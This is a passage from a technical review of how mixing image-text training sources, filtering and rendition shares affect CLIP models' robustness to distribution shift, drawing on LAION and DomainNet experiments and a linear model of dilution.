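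The method also worked for larger combinations. Averaging the outputs of a single model trained on 5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION with those of a model trained on 5 million pairs from Conceptual Captions gave a result on the same line as a model trained on all 15 million. Averaging six models, one for each source, also reproduced the line of the six-source mixture. The agreement in the three-source test can be only approximate, because Conceptual Captions had half the weight in the average but supplied a third of the pairs in the mixture. The average also predicts which line a mixed model will lie on, but not how far up that line.

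There is a theoretical reason why averaging might work. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, studied language models and proved a result about the best possible predictor for a mixture. Let λᵢ be the share of source i, Dᵢ(x) the probability of input x in that source, and pᵢ the best predictor for that source alone. The best predictor for the mixture is then

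p(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) pᵢ(y | x), where wᵢ(x) is proportional to λᵢ Dᵢ(x)

If all sources have the same inputs and differ only in what is paired with them, each source's weight equals its share, and a fixed average of the predicted probabilities is exact. In *MixMin* (2025), Thudi, Rovers and colleagues derived the same condition for two common training losses.

Image sources do not meet this condition. Suppose that sketches make up 10% of one source and 1% of another, that the sketches in both are similar, and that a mixture contains equal parts of each source. For a sketch, the weight on the first source should be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91, while a fixed average gives it 0.50. An ideal model trained on the mixture would therefore make almost the same predictions on sketches as a model trained only on the first source, and mixing would hardly dilute that model's robustness on them. The CLIP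 mixtures followed the fixed average instead. The comparison is loose, because CLIP's loss is not the one in the theorem and Nguyen and colleagues averaged logits rather than probabilities. It suggests that dilution is a property of models with limited data and capacity, and that it might be weaker in a larger model.

In language modelling, averaging has worked better for choosing data mixtures than for approximating the models trained on them. Belenki and colleagues used averaged predictions to help rank mixtures of text sources by expected loss, which raised a linear predictor's rank correlation with the true losses from 0.65 to 0.95. Thudi and colleagues found good mixtures using small models trained with 1% of the compute of a full run, but a model retrained on the chosen mixture could be far more accurate than the average of the small models.

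Other researchers average the models' weights instead of their outputs. *MergeMix* (2026) describes searching for the best merging weights and using them as the data proportions, and *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) extends weighted merging to pretraining. Merging avoids running several models, but the models must have similar parameters, usually because they started from the same model. Belenki and colleagues found that merging can give nonsensical results for models trained separately from scratch, as the six CLIP models were. Even when the models share a starting point, the merged model may not behave like a model trained on the mixed data. In *Merge to Mix* (2025), merged image classifiers were on average 6.3% more accurate than models fine-tuned on the corresponding mixtures.

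### A linear model of dilution

Nguyen and colleagues explain both the straight lines and the dilution with a small mathematical model. It has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, which are equally common. An example from a source is

x = yθ + (‖θ‖ / ρ) z

Here θ is a vector that records how strongly each feature is associated with the class in that source, z is random noise, and ρ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. A simple learning method estimates θ by averaging yx over the n training examples. The model then classifies a new example by the sign of its inner product with this estimate.

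In this model, a shortcut can appear as a feature that correlates with the class in the training data and the ordinary test, but less so in the shifted test. Each test has its own vector: θ_ID for the ordinary (in-distribution) test and θ_OOD for the shifted (out-of-distribution) test. Accuracy on a test is higher when the training vector's direction is closer to that of the test's vector.

The inner product adds up contributions from all d features, so with many features it follows approximately a normal distribution. The accuracy on a test set is then

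acc_test = Φ( cos(θ_test, θ) ρ_test ρ α / ξ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α² = n/d is the number of examples per feature, and ξ measures the noise that the training method adds. The probit transformation is the inverse of Φ, so it leaves only the expression in brackets. When that expression for the shifted test is divided by the one for the ordinary test, ρ, α and ξ cancel:

slope = cos(θ_OOD, θ) ρ_OOD / ( cos(θ_ID, θ) ρ_ID )

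Models trained on the same source therefore lie on one line through the point of random guessing, regardless of training method or number of examples. The line's slope depends only on the direction of the training data and the two tests. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the shifted test is harder, so the slope is below 1, and a slope closer to 1 means a more robust model.

Training on a mixture of n₁ and n₂ examples replaces θ with the weighted average

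θ_mix = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The paper's second theorem states that the slope of the mixture lies between the slopes of the two sources. The numerator and denominator of the slope formula are proportional to the inner products of θ_mix with the test vectors, so both change linearly as the share of one source increases. As long as the denominator stays positive, the ratio of two such quantities either only rises or only falls, so it stays between its values at the two ends. In a linear model, averaging two trained models is also equivalent to training on the combined data, which explains why averaging their outputs gives the right line.

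In a two-dimensional example, the ordinary test points at 0° and the shifted test at 60°, with equal signal-to-noise ratios. The horizontal feature could stand for photographic texture and the vertical one for outline. Source A points at 10° and has a slope of cos 50° / cos 10° = 0.65. Source B points at 25° and has a slope of cos 35° / cos 25° = 0.90. Both vectors have length one, so an equal mixture points at 17.5° and has a slope of cos 42.5° / cos 17.5° = 0.77. The last column gives the accuracy on the shifted test of a model with 75% accuracy on the ordinary test.

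| Training data | Direction | Slope | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10° | 0.65 | 67% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 13° | 0.70 | 68% |
| Half of each | 17.5° | 0.77 | 70% |
| 20% A, 80% B | 22° | 0.85 | 72% |
| B only | 25° | 0.90 | 73% |

Doubling the size of the equal mixture multiplies α by √2. Accuracy rises from 75% to 83% on the ordinary test and from 70% to 77% on the shifted one, but the slope stays at 0.77. This matches the 30-million-pair experiment, where more data from both sources left the line almost unchanged.

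### Filtering with a robust model

The same mathematics offers an explanation for LAION's filter, which kept only pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored as matching. In the third theorem, a pretrained model is used to select training examples. It is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data, so its slope is higher but still at most 1. The chance of keeping an example never falls as the example's agreement with the pretrained model rises. Under these conditions, a model trained on the selected examples will on average have a higher slope than one trained on all of them, but no higher than the pretrained model's.

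The proof treats filtering as a kind of mixing. It assumes normally distributed noise that is equally strong in every direction. Selecting examples by their agreement with the pretrained vector then changes the data only along that vector. The expected result is

θ_filtered = θ_unfiltered + c θ_pretrained, with c > 0

and the theorem on mixtures applies. If the unfiltered data have the direction of source A, the filter that of source B, and c = 0.5, filtering raises the slope from 0.65 to 0.73.

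The condition on the pretrained model is essential because, by the same argument, a filter that is less robust on some test than a model trained on the unfiltered data would lower the slope on that test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that OpenAI's CLIP has a higher slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl.

*DataComp* (2023) trained models on Common Crawl with and without filtering, and its results allow a rough check of the prediction. With 1.28 billion samples seen in training, the unfiltered model reached 45.9% on ImageNet and an average of 37.8% on its shifted versions. Keeping only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores raised these figures to 57.8% and 47.4%. A larger unfiltered model, trained ten times as long, reached 72.3% and 61.2%. On the probit scale, a straight line between the two unfiltered models predicts a shifted accuracy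 of about 48% for a model with 57.8% on ImageNet. Filtering therefore made the model much more accurate, but on average no more robust than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Two models make a crude baseline, and the average may hide gains on particular tests. Still, this filter appears to improve mainly accuracy, which the theorem does not address.

Filtering also leaves fewer pairs, so a long training run repeats them more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a filter like LAION's kept about 10% of a pool of 128 million pairs. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered pairs scored 7.5 percentage points higher, on average over 18 tasks, than the model trained on the whole pool. The model trained on the whole pool took the lead after about 450 million samples, when the other model had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times. The linear model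 doesn't account for repetition, because it treats every example as new.

### Which difference between the sources matters

The mixing experiments keep the number of pairs, the model and the training method constant, but replacing half of YFCC with LAION still changes the share of drawings, the classes, the backgrounds and the captions all at once. Nguyen and colleagues compared the sources' caption lengths, image sizes and aspect ratios in samples of 10,000 pairs, but did not report how often each ImageNet class occurs, or in which styles. To isolate one property, an experiment must change it within a single corpus, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) did for style in LAION.

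Class distribution shift is therefore a possible cause of these results, but there is no direct evidence for or against it. Shutterstock's advantage on sketches could come from its many drawings, from drawings that cover more of the ImageNet classes, or from captions that name the object plainly. Pooling the sources could also have created a new correlation between style and class. The linear model can't represent effects of class frequency, because its two classes are always equally common. It also gives each source a single direction, so it can't describe a model that uses one feature for photographs and another for sketches.

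The small budget is another limit. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, about 27 times as many as the fixed-size mixtures contained. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over, since earlier work had found that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer shared the robustness trend of OpenAI's models, and that classifiers trained on only 1% of a dataset stayed on the same line as those trained on all of it. This is good evidence that a source keeps its line as the dataset grows, but weaker evidence about mixtures, because a larger model might learn to treat each kind of image separately.

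The best mixture can also change with scale when one source is scarce. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on a small set of Wikipedia articles mixed with plentiful web text. A longer run repeats the articles more often, which reduces their value. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in a run one-sixteenth as long differed from the best share in the full run by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhou and colleagues also shrank the set of articles, so that the short run repeated them as often as the full one, the difference fell to 0.10. YFCC and LAION were equally plentiful in the 15-million-pair experiments, so repetition did not distort that comparison. Repetition would matter in a large mixture that included WIT, which has only 5 million pairs.

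### Later evidence on mixing sources

Several later studies found that combining sources helps, which at first seems to contradict dilution. In *DataComp*, adding Conceptual Captions 12M, YFCC, RedCaps and Shutterstock to CLIP-filtered web data raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the six-source study, translated the captions of 128 million web pairs into English. It then compared training on pairs selected by their original captions, pairs selected by their translations, and both sets together, using the same number of training steps for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the longer of the study's two training runs.

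| Training captions | ImageNet | Shifted test sets | Shifted / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.4 | 34.0 | 0.82 |
| Translated | 42.7 | 34.7 | 0.81 |
| Both | 45.6 | 36.9 | 0.81 |

The combination was the most accurate on both measures. Its size does not explain the gain, because single-source sets of similar size did clearly worse. But the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Mixing moved the model up its existing trend line, with no sign of a shift to a better one, so the result is compatible with dilution. It does count against reading the six-source study more broadly, as evidence that adding a second source is simply a mistake.

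Mixing can also help when the images stay the same and only the captions vary. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) combined original captions with ones written by a vision-language model and found that an intermediate ratio, 75%, worked best. Unlike mixing YFCC with LAION, combining captions can supply different information about the same image.

The clearest parallel to dilution comes from text. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, combined questions from different sources and got the best results in mathematics, code and science with at most two sources. Adding more brought in weaker questions, and the greater variety did not make up for them.

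*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) studied models that both interpret and generate images, and found that web pairs from the MetaCLIP collection and stock images from Shutterstock had different advantages. The researchers combined these advantages in one model by using the MetaCLIP pairs to teach it to produce text from images and the Shutterstock pairs to teach it to produce images from text, rather than pooling the sources. This solution does not transfer directly to CLIP, which has only one training objective, and the study did not measure robustness to shifted test sets.

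Comparisons of released models give weaker evidence because the models can differ in their training methods as well as their data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models of the same nominal size on deliberately altered images, and the model trained on several combined sources resisted the alterations best. However, resistance to altered images is a different property from accuracy on sketches or unusual viewpoints.

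## Replacing photographs with drawings and paintings in LAION

A group at the University of Tübingen varied the share of renditions within a single corpus, LAION, to separate the effect of style from the other differences between web sources. This followed an earlier experiment that tested whether CLIP recognizes sketches only because it trained on nearly identical ones.

### Removing images that resemble the test sets

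ImageNet-Sketch is a hard test for a model that has seen only photographs, but LAION also contains drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION's 400M release, and of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors in a trained CLIP model. Each test image tᵢ then has a nearest-neighbour score for a training set D:

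sᵢ(D) = max s(tᵢ, x), over all images x in D

Accuracy rose with this score. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near copy. The correlation alone doesn't show that the copies caused the difference, because simple, popular subjects may be both easier to recognize and more often copied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and trained new models.

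They started from LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with duplicates and near duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image, that is, every x with s(tᵢ, x) > sᵢ(ImageNet). The remaining data were no more similar to any test image than ImageNet is. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Pairs removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
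|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3M | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7M | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned for six test sets | 12.4M | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing the training images highly similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered the LAION model's accuracy there by about 5 points, to 44.8%, which is still 31 points above the ordinary model. The added ImageNet images can't explain this advantage, because they raise accuracy on ImageNet, which also raises the ImageNet-Sketch accuracy expected of an ordinary model.

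Pruning by similarity removes particular images but leaves most of the style in place. Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Pruning deletes a LAION sketch of the same breed at 0.8 but keeps a sketch of a horse at 0.5, and the model can still learn from the horse how drawings represent animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and Kempf and colleagues later suggested that combining drawings of some objects with photographs of others may explain the result. Testing CLIP on a style it had never seen would require a classifier that finds every drawing in LAION. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubted that anyone could define what counts as a drawing, and gave tattoos and small sketches on photographed objects as difficult cases.

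### Building a domain classifier

A year later, a larger Tübingen team built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They defined the boundary by texture and gave each image one of three labels:

- *Natural* images are photographs and high-quality computer renderings that keep fine texture. Blurred photographs and photographs with watermarks count if the texture survives.
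- *Renditions* are mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture.
- *Ambiguous* images mix the two, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, or belong to neither, such as images that consist mainly of text.

One member of the team labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. A rough classifier proposed each label, and the annotator checked and corrected it. The team used 13,000 of the images for training, 3,000 to choose thresholds and 3,000 for testing. Two more members relabelled the test images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

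The team compared four classification methods, all based on a large CLIP model, and chose one for each domain. To find photographs, they fine-tuned the model to predict the three labels. To find renditions, they used a method that estimates how much more likely an image is to come from one group than from another.

They set both classifiers to a precision of 98% on the validation images, so that only 2% of the images each one accepted had a different label. Requiring such high precision lowered recall, the share of the right images that a classifier finds, to 41% for photographs and 35% for renditions. Because LAION is so large, the team still obtained about 57 million photographs, which they called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, which they called LAION-Rendition.

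Some images in LAION-Natural are not clear photographs. The precision for photographs was 95% on the separate test images, and a precision between 95% and 98% would mean one to three million such images, some of which may be drawings. Any drawings left in the dataset would help a model trained on it recognize renditions, so the measured effect of removing renditions would be too small.

### How many renditions LAION contains

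The team also used the classifiers to estimate the make-up of whole datasets, counting an image as ambiguous when the two classifiers disagreed. The strict thresholds give a lower bound for each domain. The default thresholds, which have a precision of just under 80%, give a less cautious estimate.

| Dataset | Thresholds | Photographs | Ambiguous | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | Strict | 28.4% | 63.7% | 7.9% |
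| LAION-200M | Default | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet training set | Strict | 36.0% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet training set | Default | 89.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M pruned for six test sets | Strict | 29.6% | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| LAION-200M pruned for six test sets | Default | 63.0% | 25.2% | 11.8% |

At least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 experiment's data, or about 12 million, were still renditions. LAION-200M had about 16 million by the same strict count, so pruning had left about three quarters of them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* therefore distinguishes domain contamination from *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test images. The 2023 experiment had corrected only for sample contamination.

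The real share of renditions in LAION is probably higher than either estimate. Dividing the correctly identified images by the recall gives

true share ≈ share found × precision / recall = 7.9% × 0.98 / 0.35 = 22%

Using the 41% recall measured on the test images, the estimate is 19%. The estimate from the hand labels is higher, at 26% (4,978 renditions in 19,000 images). By these rough estimates, renditions make up about a fifth to a quarter of LAION-200M.

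The test sets also mix domains. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were natural. DomainNet has the same problem. It covers 345 classes in six domains (photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles), and 111 of 1,000 images sampled from its photographs were renditions. The team ran the strict classifiers on all the test sets and kept only images from the intended domain, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564.

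### Replacing photographs at a fixed size

For the main comparison, the team trained four CLIP models from scratch, each on about 57 million image-text pairs. One model used only LAION-Natural. Two used LAION-Mix, in which renditions from LAION-Rendition replaced 13 or 16 million of the photographs, and the fourth used a random sample of LAION-200M. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five photographic test sets and seven rendition test sets from ImageNet and DomainNet.

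| Training data | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Photographs, original | Renditions, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| LAION-Mix, 13M renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| LAION-Mix, 16M renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Replacing 23% of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on cleaned rendition tests from 17.8% to 40.8%. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 39.7% to 39.0%. The model trained on photographs alone did better on the original rendition tests than on the cleaned ones, presumably because the original tests include some photographs. Without cleaning, the gap would have appeared about four points smaller.

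The comparison with LAION-Mix is more informative than the one with the random sample. LAION-Natural lacks both the renditions and most of the ambiguous images in a random sample, so either could explain the difference. LAION-Mix avoids this problem because it contains only images that passed one of the two strict filters. The random sample performed almost as well on renditions as the mixture with 13 million of them. If a fifth to a quarter of LAION consists of renditions, as the checks above suggest, the random sample had about as many as that mixture. The ambiguous images may also have helped. The team expected images that combine both styles to do so, but did not test this.

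The team repeated the comparison between LAION-Natural and random LAION samples at sizes from 4 million to 57 million pairs, and divided the accuracy of the LAION-Natural model by that of the random-sample model. On the cleaned tests, this ratio was about 1 or higher for photographs and about 0.4 for most rendition sets. It changed little as the datasets grew, so adding photographs did not close the gap. The team expects the pattern to hold for larger datasets, although 57 million pairs is only a seventh of the amount OpenAI used.

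Effective robustness followed the same pattern. Models trained on the different LAION subsets were about equally robust on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which all consist mainly of photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the models trained on LAION-Natural were the least robust of the LAION models and much closer to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The few renditions in ImageNet itself seem unimportant, since ResNet-50 models trained with and without them performed about equally well.

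Given these results, most of the 31-point advantage that survived pruning in the 2023 experiment probably depended on the millions of drawings left in the training data. Even allowing for some drawings that the filter missed, CLIP still learned something about drawings from photographs, because 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) provides indirect support from models already trained on web data. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP performed worse on datasets less similar to ImageNet. This evidence is weaker because fine-tuning can also make a model lose features it learned earlier.

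The low accuracy on renditions of the model trained only on photographs is only weak evidence that it uses a shortcut, because it may never have learned what drawn objects look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* mentions reliance on texture as one possible shortcut, which earlier research had proposed for ImageNet models.

### The best mixture of photographs and renditions

The team also varied the ratio of renditions to photographs while keeping the total size constant, and repeated this at several sizes. They plotted accuracy on photographs against accuracy on renditions and defined the best mixture as the point furthest from the origin:

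score = √(acc_photographs² + acc_renditions²)

On the cleaned tests, this formula gives 43.5 for LAION-Natural, 56.4 for the mixture with 13 million renditions and 57.1 for the one with 16 million.

The published paper contradicts itself about the best ratio of renditions to photographs. The text says it is between 1:3 and 1:1, but the figure caption says it is between 1:1 and 3:1. Only 1:1 falls in both ranges. The scores above only show that the result was still improving when renditions reached 28% of the data, so they don't settle which range is right. A developer who cares mainly about photographs would want fewer renditions than the ratio that maximizes this score, because the score weights the two domains equally.

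It is also unclear whether LAION has too few renditions by this standard. Its ratio of renditions to photographs is about 1:4.4 according to the default classifiers, which is below the ranges in both the text and the caption. According to the hand labels, the ratio is about 1:1.9, which is within the range in the text but below the one in the caption.

In a separate experiment, the team added renditions to a fixed number of photographs, so the dataset grew. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. The models therefore learned features from photographs that were also useful for renditions, although adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but the gains shrank quickly. In the fixed-size experiment, this benefit was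 too small to make up for the photographs removed.

### Differences in classes and captions

Replacing photographs with renditions may also change which objects the training data show. The team did not control the class distribution and expected it to differ between LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. DomainNet, for example, includes dragons and mermaids, which people draw much more often than they photograph. Removing renditions removes most images of such classes, so a model may fail on a drawn dragon because it has hardly seen dragons in any style.

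The classifiers used to select LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition very probably added to the class imbalance, because they filtered the test sets unevenly. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 images of each class. The photograph classifier kept 36% of all the images but discarded all 50 for 15 of the 1,000 classes. If it had kept images at the same rate in every class, the chance of losing any particular class would have been 0.64⁵⁰, less than one in a billion. The rendition classifier kept 68% of ImageNet-Sketch but discarded every image of nine classes.

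Suppose, for example, that owls appear in 100 of every million photographs and 500 of every million renditions. LAION-Natural would then contain 5,700 owls. After 13 million renditions replaced the same number of photographs, the dataset would contain 4,400 photographed owls and 6,500 drawn ones, or 10,900 in total. If the model gets better at recognizing drawn owls, the reason may be partly the new style and partly the larger number of owls.

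Accuracy on photographs fell slightly, which suggests that class frequency was not the main cause of the 23-point gain on renditions. If renditions generally contained many more examples of the tested classes, accuracy on photographs might also have risen. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model was also trained on 13 million fewer photographs, and any benefit from more frequent classes could have offset that loss. Classes that are almost never photographed can explain only a little of the gain, because DomainNet's photographic part still had images of 339 of the 345 classes after cleaning.

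Class differences could also make the measured gain too small. In the owl example, owls are five times as common among drawings as among photographs, so a model can learn to favour "owl" whenever it sees a drawing. On ImageNet-Sketch, which originally had about 50 images per class, such a preference would raise accuracy on the few classes that people draw often and lower it on the many others. A model trained on LAION-Natural has little chance to learn this shortcut because the dataset contains few drawings. The average accuracies don't measure how often this happened with LAION-Mix.

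Captions are another uncontrolled difference. A drawing on a stock-image site may have a caption naming both the object and the style, while a photograph on a shopping site may have only a product code. If renditions have more descriptive captions on average, replacing photographs with them improves the captions as well as changing the style. LAION-Rendition may also include near copies of test images, because the team took it from LAION-200M without the earlier pruning. These near copies probably account for only a small part of the gain, since removing such images in the 2023 experiment lowered scores by about 5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3 on ImageNet-R.

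A stricter experiment would identify the objects in both sets and choose renditions with the same class frequencies as the photographs they replace. It would also match the captions or rewrite them in a common form. The Tübingen team left the analysis of classes to future work. Kempf and colleagues have since held the class distribution constant across styles on smaller datasets, of about 0.5 to 10 million samples, and still found a large gap between models trained with and without the test style. They suggested using LAION-Natural for a larger version but lacked the computing resources to run it.

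## When a style appears with only some classes

Kempf and colleagues at the University of Freiburg wanted to separate the effect of style from that of class frequencies. They worked on a smaller scale than the Tübingen team and used labelled images, which let them choose the styles in the training data and the classes within each style. In its simplest form, their question was whether a CLIP model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches of only cats, can recognize a sketch of a dog.

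*Compositional generalisation* means recognising a class in a style when the model has seen both in training, but never together, such as the class "dog" and the style "sketch". *Domain generalisation* means recognising objects in a style that was entirely missing from training. In these experiments, models that had seen some sketches usually did no better on new ones than models that had seen none, even though domain generalisation seems the harder task. This is probably because of class distribution shift between styles.

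### DomainNet and the four training mixtures

The styles came from DomainNet, the collection of 345 classes in six domains that the Tübingen team had used for testing. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), which introduced DomainNet, reports that its makers found most of the images by searching for a class name together with a style name, then hired 20 annotators to remove bad results. DomainNet has 596,010 images according to *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020), with an average of about 510 photographs, 220 sketches and 150 clipart images per class. Because every style covers the same classes, an experimenter can correlate style with class by leaving some classes out of one style.

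DomainNet has labels but no captions, so Kempf and colleagues wrote captions from six templates, such as "a sketch of a lion". A random half of the captions named the style ("sketch", "drawing"), and the rest used a neutral word ("image", "picture"). They added these pairs to a base corpus of ordinary image-text pairs. In the main experiments, the base corpus was ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. All the main models had a ResNet-50 image encoder.

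For each of the five non-photographic styles, they compared four mixtures. With sketches as the test style, the mixtures contained these classes:

| Mixture | Photographs | Clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | All | None | None |
| Other styles, no sketches | All | All | None |
| Photographs and some sketches | All | None | 330 classes |
| All styles, some sketches | All | All | 330 classes |

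The "no sketches" mixture tests domain generalisation, and the two mixtures with some sketches test compositional generalisation. The test for all four models consisted of sketches of the 15 remaining classes, among them lion, penguin, pizza, saxophone and tractor. Kempf and colleagues drew these classes at random from the 147 that correspond exactly to one ImageNet class, allowing at most one from each broad category (furniture, mammals, tools and so on). They also rejected a few candidates that were too similar to classes already chosen.

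The model chose among all 345 class names, so it could mistake a sketch of a lion for a dog or a teapot as well as for a penguin. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. Accuracy is averaged over the 15 classes with equal weight.

### Keeping the classes and the size steady

ImageNet-Captions alone would have been a poor base because its classes differ from DomainNet's. ImageNet distinguishes more than 100 breeds of dog, while DomainNet has one class for all dogs. DomainNet also has no counterpart for 550 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the photographs had come only from ImageNet, adding clipart and paintings would also have introduced objects that the photographs lacked, and any improvement could have come from those objects. Kempf and colleagues therefore added DomainNet's photographs to every mixture, so the photographs-only model learns from labelled pictures of all 345 classes,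 under the names that the test uses.

They made room for new styles by subsampling every domain by the same factor. Suppose three domains have 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 images, and the mixture may contain 35,000 in total. The 70,000 images must be halved, so the domains shrink to 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000, and their ratio stays 4:2:1. Within each domain, a class that had 200 images now has about 100, and a class that had none still has none.

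The mixtures' sizes are comparable only within one test style. There are more than three times as many doodles as clipart images, so the mixtures for testing on doodles and on clipart can differ in size. The photographs-only set is the same for every test style and slightly smaller than the other mixtures.

These controls reduce class distribution shift but don't remove it, and the experiment deliberately includes one kind. In the mixtures with some sketches, test classes such as lions have no sketches, so P(lion | sketch) is zero. This also makes the test classes rarer overall. By DomainNet's average counts before subsampling, a class with both photographs and sketches has about 730 images, and one without sketches has 510.

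Because of subsampling, adding sketches of other classes also reduces the number of lion images in the other styles. In the toy case, suppose the domain of 10,000 images consists of such sketches. Without them, the other two domains would shrink only from 60,000 to 35,000 images, a factor of 0.58 instead of 0.5. Adding the sketches therefore removes about 14% of the lion images in the other styles, a small handicap unrelated to shortcuts.

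### What partial exposure to a style does

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Each column tests a different style, always on the same 15 classes.

| Training mixture | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Other styles, test style absent | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
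| Photographs, test style for 330 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All styles, test style for 330 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All styles, test style for all 345 classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles to the photographs raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training data included no DomainNet sketches. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches a lot, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered it. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognizing clipart. Adding other styles made no difference to accuracy on paintings, which are often as detailed as photographs.

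Adding sketches of the other 330 classes then lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Accuracy rose, to 44.3%, only when the training data also included sketches of the 15 test classes. The model could evidently learn to recognize drawn lions and tractors, but sketches of other classes did not help it do so.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that compositional generalisation can be weaker than domain generalisation. The two-point drop is thin evidence for this on its own. The spread over the three runs was 1.4 points for one mixture and 0.8 for the other, and it doesn't include variation from the choice of classes, because all the runs used the same 15. Partial exposure gave a slightly higher score on clipart and paintings.

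Whether partial exposure to the test style helps or hurts also varies between training set-ups. The study tests six set-ups (the main one, two with other image encoders, two with other base corpora and one with another loss function) on both clipart and sketches, which makes 12 comparisons. When the training data included all the other styles, partial exposure did worse than no exposure in five comparisons and better in seven. When photographs were the only other images, it did worse in 10 of the 12. The safer conclusion is that seeing 330 of 345 classes in a style gives little or no help with the remaining 15, and often does harm when the only other images are photographs.

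### The shortcut from style to class

A possible explanation is that the model learns a shortcut: a sketch must show one of the classes it has seen as sketches. This rule is always true for the DomainNet sketches in training but always false in the test.

The formula from Yang and colleagues multiplies the evidence from an object's shape by P(sketch | y) / P(sketch), which measures how common sketches are in class y compared with the whole dataset. If all classes are equally common and the 330 classes with sketches are sketched equally often, this factor is 345 / 330 ≈ 1.05 for those classes and zero for the other 15. A model that followed the training frequencies exactly could therefore never classify a sketch as a lion, even if the sketch clearly showed a mane.

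Real models are less strict. Suppose that the shape of a drawn animal makes "lion" 60% likely and "dog" 40%, and that 20% of dog images in training are sketches. Suppose also that the model behaves as if 2% of lion images were sketches, although the true number is zero. The scores are then

lion: 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012

dog: 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.080

Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 13% for "lion" and 87% for "dog". A model that had never seen a sketch would not adjust for style and would answer "lion".

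The shortcut barely helps in training. If a model knows nothing else about a sketch, guessing among all 345 classes gives a loss of 5.84, and narrowing the choice to 330 lowers it by only log(345 / 330) = 0.04. But the same rule can cause severe errors on sketches of the other 15 classes. A model may therefore learn the shortcut even though it gains almost nothing from it, and its average performance on the training distribution would hardly reveal this.

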